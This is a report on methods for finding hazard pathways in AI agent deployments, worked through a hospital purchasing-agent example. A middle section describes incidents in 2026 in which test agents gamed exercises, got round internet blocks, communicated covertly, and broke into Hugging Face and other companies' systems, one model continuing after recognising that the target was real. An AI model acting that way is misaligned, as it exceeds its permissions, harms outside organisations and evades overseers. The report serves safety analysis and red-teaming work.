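| Not given | The agent orders no infusion sets when a hospital's usable sets will run out before the next delivery (H1). |
| Given wrongly | The agent orders sets that don't fit the pumps when the old sets are running low (H1). It orders non-sterile gloves for an operating theatre (H2). It orders gloves at a third above the market price when cheaper ones are available (H3). |
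| Wrong time or order | The agent orders saline too late for it to arrive before the stock runs out (H1). It orders a substitute for all twelve hospitals before a nurse has tried one on a pump (H1). |
| Wrong duration | The agent ends a standing order for saline while a hospital still needs it (H1). It keeps a standing order running after the ward that used the item has closed (H3). |

Each entry names the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances are essential, since the hospitals would never have given the agent an ordering tool if every order were unsafe. The circumstances also have to be facts, not the agent's beliefs. An entry such as "The agent orders a substitute when it thinks the supplier has closed" would mix the unsafe action with one of its possible causes, and the analysts might then overlook the other causes.

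The analysts should fill in a cell even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard might fail or be too weak. For example, they should record an excessive order even if the £20,000 limit would probably stop it.

The hospitals have eight control actions, so the grid has 8 × 4 = 32 cells. Duration doesn't apply to approving an order, cancelling an order or updating the model, which leaves 29 cells. If the analysts check each cell against each of the three hazards, they have 87 questions to answer.

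In a Japanese guidance note on STPA, 向山 (2025) warns that analysts who look for dangerous scenarios directly in the diagram, without first filling in a template, may look at the system from too few angles and leave large gaps. Filling in a template is comparatively mechanical, which ensures some coverage and makes the work easier to explain. Analysts may still drop an entry that plainly could not happen, as long as they record why.

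### From an unsafe action to its causes

For each entry the analysts then look for loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could come about. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely. If the agent orders no infusion sets when the usable ones are about to run out, the reasons might be:

- A failure. The vendor's service is down for the weekend.
- A poor decision rule. The agent reorders when 50 sets are left, which was enough until the hospital opened another ward.
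- An unsafe command from another controller. A manager has told the agent to hold back orders until the new financial year.
- A false picture of the situation. The agent takes the shelves to be full when they are not.

The last of these needs a further explanation, because the analysts can't correct a false picture without knowing where it came from. In a full scenario, for example, a hospital has 40 infusion sets that fit its pumps and 200 that don't. The stock database uses one code for both, so the agent sees a count of 240 and orders nothing. No nurse has opened a new box, so nobody reports the problem before the 40 usable sets run out.

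This scenario has at least three causes: the shared code, the missing record of which pumps each hospital uses, and the lack of a check when goods arrive. Separate codes for the two kinds of set would correct the count. The analysts can find these causes and this fix without guessing that the agent would misread an email. A supplier who packed the wrong sets by mistake could start the same chain of events.

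They also look for correct commands that nobody carries out properly, such as when the agent orders the right sets but the supplier ships others. To cover attacks, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could fake, alter, block or read a command or its feedback. For example, a dishonest supplier might falsely confirm a delivery so that the agent doesn't reorder. A single STPA can therefore cover misuse as well as autonomous action.

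Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a real outage that resembles the infusion-set scenario. Google uses software that reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 this software received incorrect usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google's system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. The engineers had looked closely at how the software adjusted quotas but understood less about how it got each service's usage figures.

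### What a finished grid establishes

Leveson and Thomas call their four categories "provably complete". A controller either gives a command or doesn't, so "given" and "not given" already cover every case. The questions about timing and duration are reminders to check particular ways in which giving a command can go wrong. This division is exhaustive by definition, like the one between misuse and everything else, but it is more useful for a search because someone who works on a ward can answer a question such as "What happens if this order comes too late?"

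A finished grid shows that someone has asked every applicable question about each control action in the diagram, but it does not guarantee that the diagram includes every controller, command or information channel.

Suppose that the hospitals' deployment has ten control actions but the diagram omits two of them: the agent can also order through a form on a supplier's website, and the distributor can replace an out-of-stock item with a similar one. The analysts finish all 32 cells of their grid, but a grid for the full deployment would have 40. They have therefore covered 80% of the full grid, though they can't calculate that figure because they don't know about the two missing actions.

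The hard cases from earlier show how much this method depends on the diagram. The attack tree for fraudulent payments missed the glove fraud, but the grid has a row for setting a preferred supplier, so the analysts have to ask what happens if someone sets the wrong one. The row for updating the model also gives them a chance to find the behaviour that the vendor's engineer planted. Nothing in the grid would prompt them to consider the five agents competing for saline, because the other four hospital groups aren't in the diagram.

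A filled-in cell may also be incomplete. "Not given" applies to thousands of products, on ordinary days and during strikes, floods and epidemics. The four questions don't list those circumstances, so two competent teams could write different entries in the same cell and both call it finished.

The other grids have the same limitation. An FMEA covers only the parts and failures on the analysts' list, a HAZOP only the sections they marked on the drawing, and a STRIDE analysis only the data flows they drew. A control structure also tends to leave out physical facts, such as which objects are near each other. The hospitals' diagram wouldn't show that a storeroom keeps two similar boxes of infusion sets on the same shelf.

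Some mistakes in the diagram do little harm. According to Leveson and Thomas, if analysts mislabel a command as feedback, they will usually find the same scenarios later, when they consider missing or delayed feedback. Omissions are worse, and the hospitals could look for them by comparing the diagram with the ordering tool's permissions and the logs of what the agent has done, then showing the diagram to someone in each role. The level of detail also matters, and Google found this a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop.

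Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more. They are promoting their own method, and such comparisons can't reveal the scenarios that every method missed.

### Applications to AI systems

Mylius examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in 2025. The frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. A company may use a method it doesn't publish. Mylius recommends that developers name their method so that outsiders can judge the claims that rest on it.

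A developer would also struggle in practice to fill in such a grid for its customers, because the risks and the safeguards depend on where the system is used. McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety work, on what a general-purpose AI model can do, from "downstream" work, on a system in actual use. They compare a humanoid robot in a care home with the same robot in a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so designers would limit its force. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

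Engineers sometimes analyse a component without knowing where others will use it. McDermid and colleagues advised on an electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, only the rear wheels or an axle. They found it harder to deal with all these possibilities than to analyse one actual design. An AI model has many more possible uses than a motor. The vendor of the purchasing agent can analyse its own updates, but only the hospitals know which pumps they have and who reads the overseers' emails.

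The published applications of STPA to AI that come closest to everyday practice are modest. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) reports on a programme for selecting and adapting training materials about generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for four months, which took about 50 hours of work in total. The presenters described the result as accurate but not exhaustive. They studied how an organisation teaches people about AI, not how an AI system behaves.

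Mylius did his analysis only on paper, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. He also accepts that STPA gives no probabilities, so the hospitals could use it to add pathways to their list but would still need other evidence that the total risk is within their limit.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Since a grid breaks the search into small tasks with a fixed format, a language model could do some of them. Mylius argues that this is more practical than asking a model for an open-ended list of hazards, partly because people can trace each answer back to a control action and check it. The same would be true of the other grids. He reports no test of the idea, but he cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who studied the use of language models to generate safety arguments and concluded that people should treat this related use as experimental until further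 research shows it is valid. Mylius thinks newer models may soon become much more reliable at this.

The hospitals could give a model the diagram and ask for five entries in each of the 29 cells. At three minutes each, a person would need just over seven hours to review the 145 entries, so the time saved depends largely on how many are worth reading. A model can easily write something plausible in every cell, which makes the grid look finished even if the important entry is missing. The analysts could fill in one row themselves before they see the model's version, then compare the two.

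A model is less suited to drawing the diagram, because it lacks information about practices nobody has written down, such as a distributor substituting items without asking. If the hospitals give it only the vendor's manual, its diagram will reflect the vendor's idea of the deployment.

The hospitals should also avoid using the same model as both purchasing agent and analyst. McDermid and colleagues describe "common mode" failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. A model that takes "late" to mean "discontinued" when it reads a supplier's email as the agent may make the same mistake when, as the analyst, it looks for ways the agent could misread one.

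### Cost and working in stages

Filling in a grid takes time. A HAZOP of a medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, needs around 40 meetings. Mylius expects AI companies to object that STPA would slow them down, take too many staff and require expertise they lack. He mainly replies that they can do the work in stages, starting with the losses that matter most.

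He supports this with a pilot at Google, which published the results in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in one of Google's services. According to Google, an analysis of this kind at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is good evidence that a small team can find serious problems, but weaker evidence about how many incidents STPA prevents, because people who already know about an incident can more easily believe they would have foreseen it.

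Google has continued to use the method. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that later analyses of some of its most complex systems each took "engineer-weeks" and together uncovered hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. In March 2026, Thomas and two Google employees, Klein and Holthaus, taught a workshop in which participants drew a control structure for responding to software outages (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

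Starting early also saves work, because a design is usually easier to change than a finished system. A speaker at SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep online services running, advised anticipating incidents at the design stage. Before the agent starts work, the hospitals could add a separate stock code for each kind of infusion set in an afternoon, but if they waited a year, they might have to recount twelve storerooms.

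If the hospitals begin with injuries to patients, they still need the whole control structure, but they can leave H3 for later. That reduces the first stage from 87 questions to 58, which would take just under ten hours at ten minutes each, although the search for causes would take longer. The hospitals could then look at overspending in a second stage, using the same diagram. Until they do, the map should mark the other 29 questions as "not yet asked", so that nobody mistakes an empty cell for a safe one.

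## How much these methods miss, in studies and in the incidents of 2026

A missing row or branch is harder to notice than an empty cell in a grid. Psychologists have measured how well people notice such omissions, and software security researchers have counted the threats that analysts overlook. More recently, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, so outsiders can compare what happened with what the two companies had published about possible harms.

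### Branches removed from a fault tree

A fault tree works like an attack tree, but the event at the top is a failure instead of an attacker's goal. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

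Other participants made the same estimates using a shorter tree with three branches removed. Problems on the missing branches, such as a faulty ignition, could still keep a car from starting, so these participants should have given "all other problems" a much larger share.

| Participants | Share for "all other problems" with the full tree | Share it should have had with the shorter tree | Share people gave it |
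|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one set of branches removed | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, a different set removed | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Experienced mechanics | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The third column adds what people with the full tree gave to "all other problems" and to the removed branches. The mechanics should have moved 38.1 percentage points to "all other problems" but moved only 15.5, or 41% of the right amount. The students moved 16% of the right amount with one shorter tree and 28% with the other.

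*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't fully correct for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Each explanation suggests a different precaution. The hospitals could ask ward staff to write down what might go wrong before showing them the map, define its headings more clearly, or tell readers that it is unfinished.

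The layout of a tree also affects people's judgement. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two. If the hospitals' map has six entries for fraud and one for shortages, managers may worry too much about fraud.

This bias could undermine the hospitals' safety argument, which requires P(U), the probability of injury from unlisted pathways, to be at most 6 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the analysts look over their map and estimate P(U) at 3 in 10,000. If they underestimate it by the same factor as the mechanics (44.1 ÷ 21.5, or about 2.05), the true figure is about 6.2 in 10,000 and the argument fails. The factor could be quite different for purchasing agents, and may well be larger, since the mechanics had years of experience with cars.

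### Threats that analysts overlooked

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well people search for threats themselves, whereas Fischhoff's participants judged a tree that someone else had drawn. Over three years of a university course, 57 master's students used STRIDE, which divides threats into six kinds, to analyse an online publishing system for newspapers. They worked in teams of three to five and had a catalogue of typical threats to check against the system.

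Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and marked the teams' reports. They calculated two figures for each team:

- Precision is the share of the reported threats that were correct.
- Recall is the share of the applicable threats that the team found.

In the first two years, ten teams spent an average of 25 hours each on the task. The average team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Precision averaged 81% and recall 36%. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with more security controls, and precision averaged 76% and recall 31%.

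Teams varied widely around these averages. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Median recall in the first two years was only about 26%. Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found.

The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated it easy to draw the diagram and match it to the six kinds of threat, and moderately difficult to find the threats. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more threats. A manager who read the reports would have had little reason to worry, because most of what the teams had written was right.

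Professionals might do better, although the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most. The study also covers only one kind of system. On the other hand, the experts measured recall only against the catalogue, and the average team missed nearly two-thirds of the applicable threats in it despite having it in front of them. Recall might have been even lower if the experts had also counted threats to the newspaper that weren't in the catalogue.

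Recall counts every threat equally, which can mislead someone who wants a comprehensive map. Suppose ten pathways could injure a patient. Two each have a probability of 6 in 10,000 a year, and the other eight each have a probability of 0.1 in 10,000 a year. Once a team lists a pathway, the hospitals add a safeguard that cuts its probability by 90%.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways found | The two serious ones | The eight minor ones |
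| Recall | 20% | 80% |
| Remaining probability from listed pathways | 1.2 in 10,000 | 0.08 in 10,000 |
| Remaining probability from unlisted pathways | 0.8 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |
| Upper bound on the total | 2 in 10,000 | 12.08 in 10,000 |

Only Team A's map keeps the risk within the hospitals' limit of 10 in 10,000, even though Team B found four times as many pathways.

Some evidence suggests that the order of work affects which threats people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. People who considered risk at the start found twice as many high-priority threats as people who left it until the end. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. The factor of two may not hold outside this case study, but the result is a good reason not to judge an analysis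 by the number of threats it lists.

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA outperforms older methods, but their claim doesn't include a recall figure for any of the methods. Measuring recall requires a separate list of what there was to find, which Scandariato and colleagues had for STRIDE.

### How much published taxonomies cover

A hospital group that starts from a published taxonomy of AI risks could still make these omissions, because taxonomies can leave out much of the field. For the first version of the AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks from 43 documents with such taxonomies into 23 subdomains. The average document mentioned 34% of the subdomains, or about eight, and the broadest mentioned 70%, or 16.

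Some of the documents deliberately concentrated on one subject, so these figures don't show that the omissions were oversights. But a hospital that picked one of the 43 at random would have started with only about a third of the headings, and those headings are much less specific than pathways.

Slattery and colleagues built their 23 subdomains from the documents themselves, so the subdomains could have gaps too. They later added a 24th, for risks that arise when several AI agents interact. A taxonomy that mentioned all 23 would have scored 100% under the first version even if it didn't cover the five purchasing agents that compete for saline.

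### What counts as "listed"

Incidents provide another test, because anything that has happened was possible, whether or not it was in anyone's catalogue. But people who know how events turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable they were, as Fischhoff showed in 1975. Vague categories make this worse, because a reader can afterwards fit almost any accident involving an AI agent under "loss of control".

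It is therefore best to decide what counts as listing a pathway before looking at the documents. A reasonable rule is that a developer had listed a pathway if, before the incident, it published a description of who or what would act, the main steps, and who would be harmed. The description needn't identify the particular victim or software flaw. For the infusion-set failure at the hospitals, "the agent misunderstands a supplier, and a ward runs out of sets that fit its pumps" would count, but "supply problems" wouldn't.

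This rule can't account for private discussions, so staff may have known about a pathway that their company never published. A listed pathway can still lead to harm if the analysts judged it too unlikely to matter or if nobody put a safeguard in place.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a model used only for internal research. It believed the test environment was sealed off from the internet, and it switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet through a flaw in shared software, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to break in, so this was autonomous action.

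METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers relied heavily on AI to analyse the material and warn that the AI was often unreliable, so the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says any redactions important to its conclusions are marked.

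Many of the agents had exercises that, by mistake, were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI writes that a primary cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the answers they needed but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

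An analyst who tried to predict the agents' behaviour from what they stood to gain would therefore have found no reason for the attack. Starting from affordances would have worked better, because the analyst could have asked what harm an agent might do through the shared software without knowing what it believed about the scorer.

In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, listed "undermining safeguards" as a subject for further research. This doesn't count as listing the pathway under the rule above, because it names an ability but not the steps or a victim. However, OpenAI had anticipated some of the steps. It has studied cheating on tests for a decade, and it says it designed its controls partly to stop unauthorised connections to the internet. It wrote this about its controls after the incident, so the statement is weaker evidence than an earlier document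 would be, but a company is unlikely to build such controls without having considered the danger.

OpenAI describes the cooperation between agents as unexpected. It had meant most agents to work in isolation, and its account of what the controls were for doesn't mention secret messages between them. By July, though, OpenAI had several warnings:

- On 8 May an agent with a task it couldn't complete tried to get round the block on internet access and failed.
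- By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using information from messages. At around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking tests and saw that agents were exchanging messages, but the people on call advised that the tests need not stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared software. They repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

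OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. That may have been a fair description in early May, but by July all three had already occurred together among OpenAI's own agents, so the combination was less unexpected to anyone who had seen the earlier evidence.

The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The same gap can occur in any large organisation. If a hospital storeroom clerk knows that the distributor sometimes sends a different infusion set, but the analysts have never spoken to the clerk, the map will lack that pathway.

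OpenAI also had safeguards that it hadn't applied to these tests. It was already using AI to monitor the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system in use at the time might have done somewhat worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, but even an imperfect monitor would have had a better chance of catching the agents than no monitor.

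### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

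The models were doing hacking exercises with invented targets. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment, they did have access. The three models involved behaved differently when they came across real systems:

| Model | What happened | When the model saw signs that the target was real |
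|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs it broke into a real company that shared a name with the invented target, and obtained several hundred rows of data | It recognised in every run that the system was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used one security company's credentials to go further | It considered the possibility, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
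| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These incidents were autonomous actions too. In Shah and colleagues' terms, Mythos 5's behaviour looks mostly like a mistake, since the model didn't know it was harming anyone. The runs with Opus 4.7 are closer to misalignment. Anthropic considers the incidents as a whole closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models they had no internet access, which led them to take real systems for simulated ones. This plausibly explains how the incidents began, but it doesn't excuse a model for continuing to attack a company after recognising it as real.

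Under the rule, Anthropic hadn't listed this pathway. None of its sabotage pathways from October 2025 to April 2026 describes a model that attacks a stranger's computers because it mistakes them for part of a test. The closest pathway is "self-exfiltration", but none of the models copied itself anywhere. In the April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also explicitly excluded honest mistakes, which would rule out at least part of what happened.

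Anthropic wrote those lists to assess the risk of catastrophe, and the harm here was far smaller, so it would be unfair to say this refutes them. But someone who had used them as a general map of what Claude might do on its own would have missed all three incidents.

Anthropic now says that tests with only invented targets "may appear to be low-risk" and that it must change how it models such threats. This suggests that people had underestimated the danger of the test environment, though it doesn't show that anyone had formally assessed it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the internet connection, so a part-by-part analysis based on what they believed about the environment would have missed it too. The most useful precaution would have been to check the connections before starting.

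The hospitals could make a similar mistake if they tested the purchasing agent with an invented epidemic and everyone wrongly assumed that the ordering tool was disconnected. The agent might then order thousands of real ventilators. The map of the live deployment wouldn't include this pathway unless the analysts treated the test as a deployment with its own tools, permissions and surroundings.

### Missing, underrated and unguarded pathways

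The parts of each incident went wrong for different reasons, so the table shows what the companies' accounts suggest about each part instead of giving each incident a single label.

| Part of the pathway | Position before the harm | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents cheat on a test | Known, but OpenAI underestimated how far agents would go | A new assessment as the models became more persistent |
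| They reach the internet | Anticipated and guarded, but the safeguard failed | A second safeguard that didn't depend on the same software |
| They cooperate secretly | Apparently missing at first, then observed but not passed on to the right people | A rule for reporting unexpected behaviour and updating the map |
| Nobody notices them in time | Monitoring existed, but OpenAI hadn't applied it here | A check that each safeguard was on in this setting |
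| Claude's test environment has internet access | Unknown to both companies | A test of the actual connections |
| Claude mistakes a real company for an invented one | Missing from the published lists | A search that included ordinary errors |

A longer list would have helped with only some of these. OpenAI had already seen an agent reach the internet in May, so adding that possibility to a list would not have helped. It needed someone with the authority to stop the tests to recognise what the May incident meant.

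Nobody can calculate a miss rate for AI developers' maps from these cases, because that would require a count of every harmful event, including those the developers had listed correctly and those nobody had noticed. The known incidents are also a biased sample. Anthropic found its three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had detected the activity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

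The hospitals can still use the distinction in their own map. For each pathway, they could record how likely they think it is, which safeguard is meant to stop it, who last confirmed that the safeguard was working, and whether anyone has seen any of its steps happen. If an overseer found a single wrong note about infusion sets, the analysts would have to update the entry even if no patient had been harmed.

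## Searching for unlisted pathways and estimating how many remain

The hospitals' analysts have now worked through lists of actors, affordances and control actions, but they will tend to miss pathways that those lists don't lead to. They can also search more freely, for example by paying people to make the purchasing agent cause harm in any way they can think of, or by studying small errors in its daily work. If two searches are independent, the analysts can use the overlap between their results to estimate how many pathways both missed.

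### Open-ended searches

Bengio and colleagues list seven methods for identifying AI risks and 14 for analysing and evaluating them. Many of these deal with known risks. A risk matrix, for example, ranks them by likelihood and impact. The table shows five of the methods that could add new pathways to the hospitals' map.

| Method | What the hospitals could do | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red teaming | Pay a team to cause any serious loss in a copy of the system that can't place real orders | Members try the attacks they already know |
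| Bug bounty | Reward anyone who reports a weakness | Outsiders can't see the storerooms |
| Expert consultation | Ask nurses, pharmacists, buyers and clerks what could go wrong | People describe what has gone wrong before |
| Delphi method | Send experts several rounds of questionnaires | Later rounds push people towards agreement |
| Field-testing | Run the agent at one hospital before the other eleven | Rare events may not happen during the trial |

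A red team's coverage depends on its members, instructions, tools and number of rounds. According to *STAR* (2024), people without a set target tend to drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, and rewards for easily identified harms make this worse. Six security specialists might send the hospitals forty variations on the hijacked email and nothing about infusion sets. The hospitals could also recruit a nurse and a storeroom clerk, and pay more for new pathways than for repeats.

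*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", but adds that the field has no coherent theory. A team with 20 findings therefore has no accepted way to estimate how much of that surface it has covered. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) suggests asking whether an exercise is meant to illustrate only a handful of vulnerabilities. The hospitals would do well to settle this before they hire anyone.

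Other models can do some of the probing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that when Microsoft's AI red team could no longer test everything by hand, it built a tool called PyRIT to help its staff work faster and cover more risks. A model could similarly send the purchasing agent thousands of supplier emails overnight, announcing delays in many different wordings. Repetition matters because an agent that misreads one notice in twenty would still pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the first few results to choose which prompts to run more often. But a model that writes emails won't discover that a storeroom keeps two similar boxes on one shelf, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still regards manual red teaming as critical for finding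 new kinds of attack.

Experts should write their own lists before they meet, so that the first person to speak doesn't set the subject for everyone else. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a 2026 review that worked roughly this way. Six reviewers each read the safety case alone and noted concerns, then later brainstormed pathways as a group and worked out four in detail. They found pathways that DeepMind's theory of severe harm did not include, such as harm from ordinary unreliability. The review took about four person-months.

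Research on software supports the same conclusion. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* cites experiments in which inspection meetings found few defects that people had not already found alone. Analysts who use the Delphi method should also keep every answer from the first round, because the method aims for consensus and can easily lose a pathway that only one expert mentions.

Incidents and near misses can reveal pathways that nobody imagined. Anthropic found its three break-ins by rereading old test records. The hospitals could check every cancelled order, every returned delivery and every stock count that a nurse corrected by hand. They would have to rely mostly on their own records because incident reporting in AI is lacking, as Bengio and colleagues note.

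After a new finding, the analysts should also review the rest of the map, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends to developers. For example, if a returned delivery shows that the distributor swaps items without asking, the analysts should review every pathway that involves a delivery.

### Estimating the total from two lists

To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. If 60% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) traces capture-recapture to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

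*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) credits Mills with the first use of capture-recapture in software. In 1972 he proposed planting artificial defects in a program and counting how many of them the testers found. A year later Basin used two testers instead, with the defects found by the first taking the place of the planted ones.

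The hospitals could do the same with two teams. Suppose Team A lists n₁ = 24 pathways, Team B lists n₂ = 20, and m = 12 are on both lists. Team A found 12 of Team B's 20 pathways, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the pathways there are, the total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together the teams have listed 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 pathways, so 8 remain.

Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias and comes with a standard error. With the hospitals' numbers, it gives a total of about 39 pathways, with a 95% interval from 30 to 48. Since the teams have already found 32, that interval leaves between 0 and 16 unlisted.

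Even that range holds only under certain conditions. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four:

- The population stays the same between searches.
- Every member of it has the same chance of capture, and that chance is above zero.
- The searches are independent.
- Nobody makes a mistake when matching the two lists.

The set of pathways changes whenever the vendor updates the agent or the hospitals fix something. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a proposal to leave security flaws unfixed until a second team has searched for them. The hospitals shouldn't leave a dangerous pathway open just to get an estimate, but they could give Team B a copy of the original system to search.

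### Shared blind spots and unequal visibility

Now suppose there are 20 more pathways that neither team could find, perhaps because nobody on either team has worked on a ward or because both teams rely on the vendor's manual. These pathways add nothing to n₁, n₂ or m, so the estimate stays at 40 while the true total is 60. The estimate implies that 8 pathways are unlisted, when there are actually 28. The interval also stays at 30 to 48, because it accounts only for chance in which pathways each team finds. Larger teams with the same backgrounds would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to 60.

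The formula can fail badly even if every pathway is visible to some extent. Suppose there are 75 pathways. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any of the 25 obvious ones and a 20% chance of finding any of the 50 obscure ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Obvious | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Found by each team | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by both teams | 16 | 2 | 18 |

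The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. The teams have found 42 different pathways, so they would expect to find 8 more, but 33 remain. Most of their overlap comes from the obvious pathways, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

Contact between the teams also lowers the estimate. If Team B sees Team A's original list and copies 4 pathways from it, each team has 24 and they share 16. The estimated total falls to 36 and the number unlisted falls from 8 to 4, although nobody has found anything new. Specialisation raises the estimate. If Team A looks mainly for misuse and Team B mainly for errors, they might share only 4 pathways, and the formula would give a total of 120.

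Specialised teams are still a good way to find pathways, even though they spoil the estimate. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers automated tests, human red teams and incidents in use together, since each has its own blind spots. If the chance of finding and fixing a weakness in round t is at least qₜ, the chance that it survives n rounds is at most:

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

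If a pathway has a 20% chance of being discovered each month, it has about a 7% chance of remaining undiscovered after a year. It will still be discovered eventually if the monthly chance falls over time, provided that the chance doesn't fall too fast. If the monthly chance starts at 20% and halves every month, the pathway's chance of remaining undiscovered never drops below about 65%, however long the search goes on. For a pathway that the red team cannot see, q is zero in every round of red teaming. The hospitals need another way to learn of it, such as a nurse who reports that the new infusion sets don't fit.

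### The chance that the next finding is new

Another method, Good-Turing estimation, uses a single stream of reports. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to Good's work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, which Good published in 1953. Suppose that staff, red teamers and bounty hunters have sent the hospitals 60 reports, many of which describe the same pathways. If nine pathways appear only once, the estimated chance that the next report describes a new pathway is 9 / 60 = 15%.

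If we shuffle the 60 reports, the last one has a 9 in 60 chance of adding a pathway missing from the other 59, because 9 of the reports contain a pathway that appears in no other report.

*STADS* (2018) applies this to fuzzing, in which a program tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Dividing 1 by the estimated chance of finding something new gives the expected wait, which is about seven more reports for the hospitals. That helps them decide whether another month of searching is worth the money.

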